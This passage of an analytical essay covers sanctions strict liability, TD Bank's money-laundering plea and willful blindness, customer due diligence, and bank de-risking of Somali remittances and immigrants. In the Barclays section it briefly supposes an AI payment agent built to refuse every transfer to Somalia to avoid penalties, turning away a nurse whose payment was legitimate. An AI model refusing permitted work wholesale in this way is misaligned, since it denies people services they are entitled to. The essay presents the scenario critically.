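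In February 2026, OFAC announced that IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school for young athletes, would pay $1,720,000 for 89 apparent violations (OFAC, 2026). The school had enrolled the children of two people whom OFAC had listed for supporting a Mexican drug cartel. The parents had signed contracts under their full names, which matched the list, but the school never checked. Much of the tuition arrived by wire from unlisted people and companies, mostly in Mexico.

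OFAC accepted that the school "may have lacked actual knowledge" that the parents were under sanctions, and classed the case as not egregious. The school told OFAC about the violations as soon as it learned of them, but OFAC was already investigating, so this did not count as self-reporting. The fixed scale gave a starting amount of $1,720,000, and the school paid all of it. OFAC treated the school's cooperation and clean record as mitigating factors and its failure to screen anyone as an aggravating one. At the current maximum for this type of sanction, 89 violations could have cost about $167 million.

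Two other settlements from 2026 show how widely penalties vary. The brokerage TradeStation reported itself and paid $1.11 million for 481 apparent violations, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). Adani Enterprises, an Indian company, paid $275 million for 32. ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) reports that Adani had bought shipments of Iranian gas despite red flags, and that OFAC considered the case egregious. The payments at issue in Adani's case were much larger, totaling more than $192 million, but its settlement also exceeded their full value.

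### Where strict liability fits

The case for strict liability is strongest when a company can find out in advance whether an act is forbidden. IMG Academy could have checked two names on a free website before signing the contracts. If OFAC had needed to prove knowledge, failing to check would have helped the school avoid liability. Strict liability would also be easy to apply to an AI agent that makes payments. A log would record whether the agent had checked a payee against the sanctions list, so nobody would have to decide what the agent knew.

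Liability without knowledge would work badly for laundering, because no list identifies dirty money. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from each restaurant account, and one restaurant in 500 launders money in a way that the bank could not reasonably detect. If the bank had to pay $150,000 a year for each launderer, penalties would average $300 per restaurant, more than the bank earns. More careful checks would not help, so the sensible response would be to close all 500 accounts. A knowledge requirement therefore protects the other 499 restaurants as well as the bank.

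One objection is that sanctions lists are much less complete than this argument assumes. Someone set up a new company days after OFAC listed SIS, and even perfect name matching would not have found it. The ownership rule is meant to close this gap, but to apply it a bank must know who owns every company it pays, which is still hard to find out in the United States. A listed person can also take a company outside the rule by selling a cousin enough shares to drop to 49%, unless the sale is a sham.

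OFAC seems to accept that checking names is not enough. After the Apple case, it advised companies to look for signs of evasion, such as business and employment connections between people and companies. But no one can look up whether a connection is suspicious, so this part of the duty has the same problem as detecting laundering. OFAC partly deals with this: when it sets a penalty, it considers whether the company had reason to know of the violation. That gives careful companies some protection, but it depends on OFAC's discretion.

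The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on lists alone. But the duty to report suspicions is better suited to covering what the lists miss than an extension of strict liability would be. If a bank notices that a new company has taken over a listed company's business within weeks, it can report this without first proving who owns the new company.

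## Choosing not to look: TD Bank's guilty plea and the duty to inquire

A US bank commits money laundering only if someone there knows the money comes from crime, which gives the bank a reason not to find out. American law deals with this in two ways, and the TD Bank case involved both. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, and regulators make banks ask questions before they suspect anything.

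TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy with three aims: failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, failing to file accurate cash reports, and laundering money. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Justice Department announcement that the IRS republished as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The Justice Department's penalty was $1.89 billion and FinCEN's was $1.3 billion. Fortune (2024) put the total for all agencies at $3.1 billion, less than the sum of the separate penalties because some payments counted toward more than one. The bank's net income in 2023 was about $2.3 billion.

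### What the software never saw

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's monitoring software left out 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted was true. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion and included most checks, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the network that carries most American wages and bills.

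The 92% figure is less damning than it looks. Most of these payments were probably wages, rent and electricity bills. If the software had flagged 2% of them, the error rate in the earlier example, analysts would have had about 46 million alerts a year to review, almost three times as many as nineteen large banks together handled in 2017. A bank can therefore reasonably leave low-risk payments unmonitored, but it has to know which ones those are. TD had not systematically reviewed its choices since 2008. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start doing so.

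The main obstacle was money, because senior executives expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose about 26%. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. Two executives responsible for the program listed staying within budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

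Nearly all of TD's changes to its monitoring were meant to reduce the number of alerts. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no new rules and removed at least nine. Around 2011 it had switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but it left them off for eleven years. During that time a supposed jewelry business deposited $122 million in cash in one account without setting off any of the roughly 161 alerts the old rule would have produced.

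TD also stopped checking what its rules missed. Banks check by examining payments just below a rule's cut-off to see whether any should have been reported. In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had abandoned such tests. A TD executive assured an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" of this kind, but TD had effectively stopped by then, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 rules.

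### The customer who wasn't on the account

Da Ying Sze, whom TD's staff knew as David, moved about $474 million through the bank's branches between January 2018 and February 2021. He deposited cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, in accounts that other people had opened, then wired the money out or used it to buy official bank checks. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions. Sze had tried many banks and found TD's rules by far the most permissive. On July 21, 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York while the account holder sat in the background. He made another for $290,000 at a different branch the same day.

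The staff noticed David's activity. In August 2020 one branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." A third manager begged his supervisors to act because his tellers were uncomfortable. The following February an employee asked how it was not money laundering, and a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

Some branch employees sent the compliance department internal reports on David's transactions, but they covered only a fraction of the total. The team that received the reports was understaffed and often behind. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches that they need not report certain customers again unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. The team told branches this about David's network, and several employees concluded that the bank had accepted the risk.

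The executive in charge of US compliance also received regular reports in 2020 that singled out the network. One named two of its companies for buying $8.5 million in official checks, almost all with cash. She was the only recipient, but she later explained that she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

TD eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but these left out David and about 30% of the suspicious activity. It also filed 564 cash reports, covering more than $412 million, that did not name him as the person making the transactions, so an investigator who searched for his name would not have found them.

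### Belief plus avoidance

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the leading American case on willful blindness, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell denied knowing about the marijuana, but the jury heard evidence that he knew about the compartment and had good reason to guess what was in it. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him if he was ignorant only because he had consciously tried to avoid learning the truth.

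The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction because otherwise a courier could escape the drug laws by not opening the compartment. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented, objecting that the instruction did not require jurors to find that Jewell thought drugs were highly probable, or tell them to acquit if he actually believed there were none.

The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its current definition in a patent dispute, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check the design against US patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found no problem. The Court held that a person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The company met both conditions. The Court took the idea from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used its definition. Kennedy,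 by then a justice, was the only dissenter. He thought willful blindness was not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

Willful blindness differs from recklessness, which is seeing a substantial risk and going ahead anyway, and from negligence, which is failing to see a risk one should have seen. *United States v. Campbell* (1992) shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Ellen Campbell, a real-estate agent in North Carolina, sold a lakeside house to Mark Lawing, a drug dealer who claimed to own a car business. He drove a Porsche to their meetings and once brought $20,000 in cash to show that he could pay. He persuaded the sellers to take $60,000 of the $182,500 price secretly in cash, so that the contract would show only $122,500, and he delivered the money in a paper grocery bag.

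The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Campbell only if she had deliberately avoided the facts. It was not enough that she should have known them, or that she was reckless or foolish. They convicted her, and the judge then overturned the verdict for lack of evidence. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, because a witness had testified that Campbell remarked before the sale that the money might be drug money. A jury could combine that remark with the Porsche and the bag of cash to find willful blindness. But the court also upheld the judge's alternative order for a new trial, so its ruling did not settle whether she was guilty. The sale would have looked the same whether she took Lawing for a successful businessman, which would make her at most careless, or thought he was probably a drug dealer and chose not to ask, which would make her willfully blind.

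### Was TD Bank willfully blind?

TD's compliance executives knew that their monitoring had gaps, but it is harder to apply the *Global-Tech* test to the crimes those gaps concealed. Suppose 0.1% of the 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions, or 14.6 million, were criminal. The executives could have been nearly certain that the bank was moving criminal money, yet any particular payment would still have had a 99.9% chance of being honest. Jewell had a belief about one car, whereas a bank that examines nothing may never form a belief about any customer, and so never meet the first half of the test.

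David's case is different because people at the bank formed a belief about him. The back-office employee who wrote "100%" plainly thought he was laundering money. The compliance executive, by her own account, was careless because she left the reports to colleagues who had never received them. She would have been willfully blind if she had expected to find laundering in them and stopped reading for that reason.

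The decision to tell branches to stop reporting comes closest to the definition of willful blindness. The team already regarded David's network as a persistent problem, and the bank chose to receive less information about it. In the bank's defense, the team had seen plenty of reports and was trying to clear a backlog. *Global-Tech* requires action taken to avoid learning a fact, and action taken to save work probably doesn't qualify.

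Another difficulty is that the people who suspected David did not set the budget. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine what different employees knew, so that a bank could not avoid liability by dividing information among them. That rule would help show that TD knew David was using other people's accounts. A court would have to extend it to combine a teller's suspicion with an executive's decision to save money and treat the two as a deliberate choice not to learn about David.

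No court had to decide this, because the laundering part of the conspiracy TD pleaded guilty to did not concern David. According to Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, it involved five employees who took payments to open accounts for people moving more than $39 million in criminal proceeds to Colombia. A company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if they break its rules. The bank did not discover what the five had done until police arrested one of them in October 2023. Its plea therefore does not mean its executives knew of the laundering or wanted it to succeed.

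In David's case, the bank admitted to inaccurate cash reports and a deficient program but did not plead guilty to laundering his money. An employee named Aquino pleaded guilty in connection with David's scheme. The IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* describes how Aquino accepted more than $11,000 in gift cards and left David's name off the cash reports, although a colleague had warned him that the activity looked like laundering. Attorney General Merrick Garland said that TD "became" a criminal by making its services convenient for criminals, which blurs the distinction between the bank and people like Aquino.

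In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, "willfully" covers reckless disregard as well as willful blindness, according to a footnote in FinCEN's order. FinCEN could therefore penalize the bank for willful failures without proving that anyone there believed a particular customer was a criminal.

### The duty to ask

Most of what TD admitted was failing to do things the law requires of every bank, whether or not it suspects anyone. One such requirement is customer due diligence, which goes beyond the ban on deliberately ignoring signs of crime and requires banks to ask about their customers. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* explains that before the current rule, banks did not generally have to know who owned or controlled the companies they served.

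Since 2018 a bank opening an account for a company has had to identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who manages it. The bank must also understand what the account is for, monitor whether the customer's activity fits that purpose, and update its information when the level of risk requires it. Banks ask where a customer's money comes from mainly during the closer checks on higher-risk customers, such as foreign officials with private banking accounts. They do not have to ask every customer.

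| Question | What the bank collects | What happened at TD |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, address, date of birth and an identification number, which it then verifies | Some branches issued debit cards to people who showed only screenshots or photocopies of Venezuelan passports |
| Who owns or controls it? | The names of owners with 25% or more, and of one manager | David controlled accounts that other people had opened for him |
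| What is the account for? | The type of business and the activity to expect | A branch employee reported that the jewelry business's cash deposits were "excessive for their type of industry" |
| Where does the money come from? | Sales records, contracts or tax returns, mainly from higher-risk customers | David deposited cash by the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the bank kept accepting it |

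These questions fill the gap in the *Global-Tech* test because the bank has to ask them before it has formed any belief about the customer. If it doesn't ask, regulators can penalize it without proving what an executive thought. The answers also give analysts a baseline for reviewing alerts.

Asking customers questions is useless if nobody acts on the answers. TD had classed the jewelry companies as high-risk and knew they were connected, because the same people signed for all of them. It reviewed the accounts periodically but monitored their payments no more closely than other customers'. It filed its first suspicious activity report on the companies only after law enforcement called, when nearly $120 million had already gone through the accounts.

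Campbell, the real-estate agent, had no comparable duty to ask about Lawing's cash. On March 1, 2026, a federal rule began requiring some people who handle house sales to report cash purchases by companies and trusts. A court in Texas struck it down 18 days later, according to the accounting firm BDO (2026). The government has appealed.

Like a duty to check a sanctions list, a duty to ask would suit AI agents because a log could record whether the restaurant's agent had requested the till receipts before it paid the supplier. A test of willful blindness would be harder to apply. If the developer had denied the agent access to the receipts so that it would never notice a discrepancy, the agent would have no suspicion that it had chosen not to investigate. A court could instead ask what the developer believed and why it had designed the agent that way.

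### FinCEN's proposal of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the due-diligence rule. They are not in force, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three changes.

Banks would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN already allows this through a temporary exemption, which the proposal would make permanent. WilmerHale welcomes the change, since asking the same customer again produces little new information.

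The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. The tax authorities issue ITINs to people who need to file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number, many of them immigrants. Both changes follow an executive order in which President Trump linked unlawful immigration to financial crime.

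The questions about immigration would be optional, but banks may come to treat them as mandatory, as they did with FinCEN's suggestion about 90-day reviews. WilmerHale also warns that a future administration or a state could investigate why a bank asked the questions and whether it passed the answers to immigration authorities.

Banks will also have less help checking what companies tell them. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the database of those reports for their own checks. Banks still have to identify the owners, but a launderer who puts a company in a cousin's name now has one less record to falsify.

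### How many questions to ask

Banks have reason to ask more questions because launderers depend on them not asking. In September 2019, TD's own compliance managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their rules against the Colombian withdrawals and that the people behind the withdrawals were moving to TD as a result. TD considered similar rules but dropped them, partly because of their effect on the "customer experience". Customers withdrew $151.8 million from cash machines in Colombia in 2021, more than five times as much as in 2018. The same evidence suggests that one bank's questions have a limited effect, since some of the launderers whom other banks turned away became TD's customers.

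When a bank asks customers to prove where their money comes from, honest customers have to answer too. Suppose a bank has 100,000 business customers, of whom 100 launder money, and that asking exposes 30% of the launderers asked and takes each honest customer an hour. If the bank asks everyone, it exposes 30 launderers and takes up 99,900 hours of honest customers' time, or 3,330 hours per launderer exposed. If it asks only the 2,000 customers with unusual cash deposits, of whom 60 are launderers, it exposes 18 and takes up 1,940 hours, or about 108 each. It misses 12 launderers whom asking everyone would have exposed, but 98,000 customers don't have to answer. Regulators prefer this risk-based approach, which works only if the bank has good reasons for choosing whom to ask. TD instead applied the same dollar limits to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business.

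The privacy objection applies even to brief questions. A customer who explains a large deposit may have to reveal a divorce settlement or a relative's illness, and the bank may then keep that information for years. The government can also put the bank's records to new uses. In June 2026 the Treasury moved to involve banks more deeply in immigration enforcement, according to ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026). A business owner who gave a bank personal details for anti-money-laundering checks would have had little reason to expect that.

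An answer can also create new obligations for the bank. Suppose the restaurant owner explains that the cash is real revenue but some of it pays a cook off the books. The bank asked about drug money and has learned of a possible tax crime, which it may now have to report, so the owner would have been safer lying. If the bank does nothing, prosecutors can later use the answer to prove what the bank knew.

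TD got into this position with customers it had already decided to drop. From 2018 to 2021 it took nearly four months on average to close an account after that decision, and for much of the time a single employee handled thousands of requests. These customers moved another $5.16 billion through the bank before TD closed their accounts, including about $168 million through accounts connected with David and one of the Colombian networks. By then TD could hardly claim ignorance. A bank that wants to avoid the same trouble can hire enough people to follow up on what it learns, but it would be cheaper to turn away the kinds of customers whose answers are likely to need following up.

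## Closing accounts by category: Barclays, Dahabshiil and money transfers to Somalia

In May 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, one of the largest companies sending money to Africa, that it would close its accounts. The bank had no specific concerns about Dahabshiil, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *United Kingdom*. It had reviewed its dealings with money transfer companies and currency exchanges, decided to reduce its exposure to the risks of the whole sector, and withdrawn its services from many of these businesses.

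A money transfer company can hardly operate without a bank. When a nurse in London hands £100 to a Dahabshiil agent, another agent pays her mother in Somalia. Dahabshiil then needs a bank account to pool the money its British agents have collected and send it abroad in bulk.

Barclays said it did not want to "unwittingly facilitate" criminal transfers, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. It feared a fine because other global banks had paid hundreds of millions for failing to prevent financial crime. It also cited a report in which its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, suggested that some businesses in the sector had been complicit in financing terrorism.

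### A temporary win under competition law

Dahabshiil sued under competition law, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. On November 5, 2013, after a two-day hearing, Mr Justice Henderson ordered the bank to keep serving the company until a full trial, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013). To get this temporary order, Dahabshiil only had to show that there was a serious issue to try and that closing its account before the trial would do more harm than keeping it open.

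Dahabshiil's evidence was that Barclays had about 70% of the market for banking services to British money transfer companies. Barclays disputed that definition of the market but offered no figures of its own, and the judge held this against it. He did not accept that Dahabshiil's failure to find another bank proved Barclays was dominant, but the failure did affect the balance of harm, because Dahabshiil would have had to stop trading without its Barclays account. Barclays was unlikely to lose any money by keeping the account open until the trial, according to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*.

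The bank's main defense was that reducing its exposure to the sector justified the closures. Henderson left that question for the trial, but the parties settled in 2014, so no court decided whether a dominant bank may drop an honest customer for this reason.

Even a final victory would have helped few other customers. If ten banks had each held a tenth of the market and all had closed Dahabshiil's accounts, the company would have been just as stranded but would have struggled to show that any of them was dominant.

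### What the transfers paid for

Money from relatives abroad was the main income for many people in Somalia, McBain reported in *Barclays vs Dahabshiil* (2013). McBain put the total at about £500 million a year from Britain and about $1.3 billion from all countries. The British figure looks too high, because it was worth about $800 million at the time, which would leave well under half of the total to come from Somalis everywhere else. The worldwide figure is easier to believe, since FinTech Futures gives a similar one of $1.2 billion, which it equates to about a third of Somalia's economy. Dahabshiil had around 100,000 customers in Britain, according to City AM's *Somali transfer firm wins right to keep banking with Barclays*.

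American banks had already closed the accounts of Somali-American transfer companies. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* describes how Somalis warned about the closures in 2012, during a famine that killed more than 250,000 people. Families used the transfers for needs such as food, water and shelter. The US Treasury replied that no agency had ordered the closures and that it had no power to make a bank keep a customer. Over the next decade, banks opened and closed the companies' accounts several times. By 2023 the companies relied mainly on couriers carrying cash.

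### Why closing an honest account pays

Suppose a bank earns £200 a year from a small customer, and a proper review of the account costs £500 a year. Even after the review, there is a 0.1% chance each year that the customer will turn out to be laundering money and that the bank will have to pay a £1 million penalty. On average that costs the bank 0.001 × £1,000,000 = £1,000 a year. The expected result of keeping the account is therefore

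£200 − £500 − £1,000 = −£1,300.

The bank closes the account because doing so costs it nothing. It does this even though it doesn't suspect the customer and keeping the account would carry only a 0.1% chance of a penalty in any year. As in the example of the 500 restaurants, the bank saves money by closing every similar account.

Three changes could alter the result. Reviews could become cheaper, for example if software did most of the checking. The law could protect a bank from penalties if it had carried out a proper review (a "safe harbor"). Or the bank could have to pay for closing an account without good reason.

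| What changes | Keeping the account | Closing the account | Cheaper for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −£1,300 | £0 | Close |
| The review costs £50 | −£850 | £0 | Close |
| Safe harbor after a £500 review | −£300 | £0 | Close |
| Safe harbor after a £50 review | +£150 | £0 | Keep |
| A wrongful closure costs £1,500 | −£1,300 | −£1,500 | Keep |

With these numbers, the account is profitable only if the bank has both a cheaper review and a safe harbor. But combining them brings back the problem that Tuch saw in giving gatekeepers broad immunity, because once the bank has done its £50 review, it has little reason to look further.

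Charging banks for wrongful closures works on its own, but it leaves them with accounts that lose money, and they would try not to open more like them. A charge that applied only to closures could therefore make it harder for new customers to get an account at all. Congress seems to have seen this problem, because the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 defines de-risking to include failing to start a relationship as well as ending one.

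The size of the customer matters as much as the risk. If the account earned £5,000 a year, the bank would make £3,500 by keeping it, even though the chance of a penalty is the same. Just Security observes that large transfer companies tend to keep their accounts while small ones lose them. It adds that a small company with impeccable records may struggle to find a bank, even as banks compete for the business of large-scale criminals.

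Bank examiners have similar incentives. They face consequences if a bank they supervise handles criminal money, but none if it closes honest customers' accounts. Lawyers writing on LexBlog blame many wholesale rejections of customers, as well as defensive reporting, on banks' fear that examiners will judge them with hindsight.

A company that runs AI agents could make the same calculation. If it earns a few cents on each transfer its agent arranges and fears a large penalty for one that reaches a terrorist group, it would save money by having the agent refuse every transfer to Somalia. The nurse in London would get a refusal, although nobody had found anything wrong with her payment.

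### How many customers lost access

In September 2014 the G20 countries asked the World Bank to survey how banks were treating money transfer companies, according to the World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking in the Remittance Market* (2015). The World Bank sent questions to governments, banks and the transfer companies. According to Just Security, about 28% of the transfer companies and 45% of their agents lacked access to banking services.

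Those percentages are rough. The GPFI, the G20 partnership that had requested the survey, wrote in its summary, *Report on the G20 Survey on De-Risking Activities in the Remittance Market*, that few private companies replied, which made it hard to generalize. The figures could be too high, because companies that had lost their accounts had more reason to reply, or too low, because companies that had gone out of business could not reply. The GPFI still considered the closures real, though more evident in some countries than in others.

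The World Bank's second survey, *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), covered correspondent banks, which hold accounts and make payments for banks in other countries. Without one, a bank in a small country may be unable to send dollars abroad for its customers. The survey received answers from 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller ones. About half of the authorities and 75% of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. More than 69% of the authorities said transfer companies were among the hardest hit, and 44% named small and medium-sized domestic banks.

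Two years later, the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC (2017), surveyed banks and found that 27% had seen a decline in their correspondent relationships. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 35%.

These surveys count a bank that lost one of its ten correspondents the same as a bank that lost its only one, though the second bank's customers would suffer far more. The surveys therefore show that the decline was widespread, but not how many payments failed because of it. The Center for Global Development's *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence* (2015) similarly describes the data as imperfect but sufficient to show that de-risking was happening.

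Just Security reports that 62.5% of nonprofits also faced obstacles to using financial services in 2020, including some running programs for the US government. The figure covers more than account closures, which are less common for charities than delayed transfers. A delay can still do serious damage when the money is for famine relief.

### Crime risk or low profit?

The US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, Rosenberg (2023) said that officials had consulted more than three dozen banks, nonprofits, regulators and others, and had concluded that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. Officials can learn a lot about banks' motives from that many interviews, but not how common each motive is.

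The answer also depends on what counts as profitability. The Treasury included the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules in its measure, as the law firm Davis Polk points out in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*. The firm accuses the Treasury of playing down the government's own role, because rising compliance costs and the threat of enforcement make many of these accounts unprofitable. The Treasury concedes in the strategy that the risk of crime is typically "a key factor" in whether a bank can keep such accounts at a profit.

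One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the bank would keep the account if the review and the penalty cost it nothing. The £200 account in the example would then be profitable, so anti-money-laundering rules caused the closure. If the account lost £50 a year before these costs, the bank would close it anyway. A bank that found evidence of fraud should close the account even if it earned £5,000 a year. A bank could truthfully give "profitability" as the reason for closing either the £200 account or the loss-making one, but a safe harbor could help only the customer with the £200 account.

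By that test, Barclays's decision looks more like a response to the rules than to weak earnings or evidence of crime. Barclays had no particular concerns about Dahabshiil, and it said publicly that it feared a fine. But it gave that explanation during a public campaign against the closures, when a bank might prefer to talk about terrorism than admit that an account earned too little.

### Less crime or less visible money?

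De-risking reduces crime only if some criminals give up when they lose their bank account. The rest may move their money through another bank or in cash. The World Bank (2015) warned when it released its survey results that turning customers away could force transactions into unregulated channels and make the system less transparent. Rosenberg made the same argument on behalf of the Treasury. Both wanted banks to keep more of these customers, and neither measured how much criminal money had moved.

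Somali-American transfer companies that lost their accounts kept sending money by other means, and their use of cash couriers is the best evidence that money still moves after accounts are closed. Before its survey, the World Bank had also noted that closures had not yet visibly affected the amount or cost of remittances, because the companies kept adapting. This helped families, but it weakens the case that closures prevent crime. If almost as much money gets through as before, some of the criminal money probably does too. However, terrorist funds are such a small part of the total that they could fall sharply without visibly changing these figures.

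Investigators lose information when a company switches to couriers, because a bank no longer monitors its payments or reports suspicious ones. They still get some information, because American transfer companies must identify many of their customers and report suspicions themselves. But if a company is complicit, its own records are the least reliable source.

Nobody seems to have measured how much crime de-risking has prevented. Until someone does, the strongest argument for de-risking is that it protects the bank, which is a different aim from protecting the public.

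### The banks' case for leaving

Barclays could see Dahabshiil's bulk payments, but it had to rely on Dahabshiil to check who had sent each £100 and who had collected it in Somalia. American banks said they could not manage the risk of sending money to a country where terrorist groups operated and the government supervised finance poorly. Davis Polk adds that monitoring some customers takes more compliance staff than a bank has. TD Bank's record shows the risk of keeping customers a bank can't monitor.

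*Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes turning a customer away as a basic tool of risk management. The Treasury accepts this up to a point. Its strategy limits the term "de-risking" to indiscriminate decisions about broad categories, so a bank that studies a transfer company and then declines its business has done nothing wrong under that strategy.

That is a good defense for one bank. But if twenty banks each study the company carefully and decline it, the company ends up with no account, just as if they had all refused without looking. Just Security argues that the government's responsibility is greatest in this situation and that it should share the risk. For example, the government could assure banks in writing that it will not penalize certain transfers, or use its embassies to pay the organizations that carry out its aid programs. Sharing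 the risk seems fairer than making one bank bear all of it, since the government both wants the money to arrive and sets the penalties.

The Treasury has also considered combining the payments of several small foreign banks into one larger customer. Ten accounts like the one in the example lose the bank £3,000 a year under a safe harbor, because each brings in £200 and needs a £500 review. As a single customer they would bring in £2,000, so the bank would make £1,500 if one £500 review were enough. Without the safe harbor, the bank would still face £10,000 a year in expected penalties, because pooling the payments does not make them less risky. The Treasury admitted that none of its recommendations was likely to be transformative by itself.

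### FATF asks for proportionate measures

In February 2025, FATF (2025) changed its international standards to help more people get bank accounts, which about 1.4 billion people worldwide did not have. Countries' measures must now be "proportionate" to risk instead of "commensurate" with it. FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and effectively reduces it.

The duties that came with the new wording matter more than the wording itself. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and banks must consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. Supervisors must consider what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into doing more than the rules require. FATF also now treats customers who open accounts remotely as potentially high-risk only if the bank has no suitable safeguards.

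In the example, simpler checks would lower the cost of the £500 review. Better supervision might also reduce the chance of a penalty for a bank that had acted reasonably. But these changes will help a low-paid worker opening a basic account more than a company sending money to Somalia, because few banks would rate the company as lower-risk. While revising its guidance, FATF asked for examples of ways to serve people in conflict zones. The revised guidance, published in June 2025, is not binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

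### US account closures and immigration policy in 2026

On June 24, Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 American consumers had abruptly lost bank accounts in recent months. Experts believed the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies.

President Trump signed an executive order on May 19 telling the Treasury to warn banks about financial crime linked to people without permission to work. FinCEN and three banking regulators issued that warning on June 5. According to Mayer Brown's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Issue Joint Advisory on Non-Work-Authorized Populations* (2026), the warning lists 18 red flags and tells banks they may treat the use of a taxpayer number (ITIN) instead of a Social Security number as a reason for closer checks.

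The advisory concerns a real kind of fraud, in which employers pay workers off the books to avoid payroll taxes. In one case, two men cashed about $89 million in checks and cost the government more than $38 million. But an ITIN is weak evidence of such a scheme. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, points out in *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026) that spouses of US citizens, foreign students and visiting researchers also use ITINs. The amount of risk these customers pose is also unknown. Banks have never collected citizenship information, so there are no reliable public figures, according to Hussein and Sweet (2026) in *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags' tied to customers in the US*.

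The advisory created no new legal duties, but Mayer Brown, a law firm, expects examiners to ask about ITINs and advises banks to record their reasons whenever they decide that a customer with one does not need closer checks. Suppose an account earns $200 a year and an ordinary check costs $50, leaving a profit of $150. If an ITIN leads the bank to do a $500 review instead, it loses $300, even if there is no chance of a penalty and the customer has done nothing unusual.

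The advisory can't explain most of the closures, because it was less than three weeks old when Berry reported them. Banks may have acted in anticipation, since they had lobbied for months against a possible order that would have made them collect citizenship information from every customer. The final order was milder than they had feared. The experts' explanation is plausible, but banks also close accounts over suspected fraud, and the total does not show how many of the 20,000 customers were immigrants.

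The Treasury told Somali-Americans that no agency wanted their transfer companies to lose their accounts. In 2026, by contrast, the administration wanted to get people to leave the country by restricting their access to banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump Treasury pushes banks to stop doing business with illegal immigrants* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that he was asking bankers to take on "the burdens of border enforcement" and said he wanted them to know their customers and report suspicious patterns. Anthony (2026), in *Is Debanking the New Immigration Policy?*, saw the advisory as pressure on banks to cut off anyone they suspected of being in the country illegally.

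If banks cut these customers off, the advisory could make payroll fraud harder to detect. NCLC expects people without accounts to rely on cash, which would expose them to theft. An employer who wants to pay wages off the books would also find it easier to recruit workers who have nowhere to deposit a paycheck.

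## What a customer can do after a wrongful closure: Farage, Coutts and the US debanking rules

A customer who thinks a bank has closed their account by mistake first has to find out why the bank closed it. Nigel Farage, the British politician who campaigned for Brexit, learned more about the reason than most people do. On April 14, 2023, Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest Group, phoned to say it would close his personal and business accounts. It called this a "commercial exit" and referred him to two letters, which gave no reasons.

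### How Farage got his file

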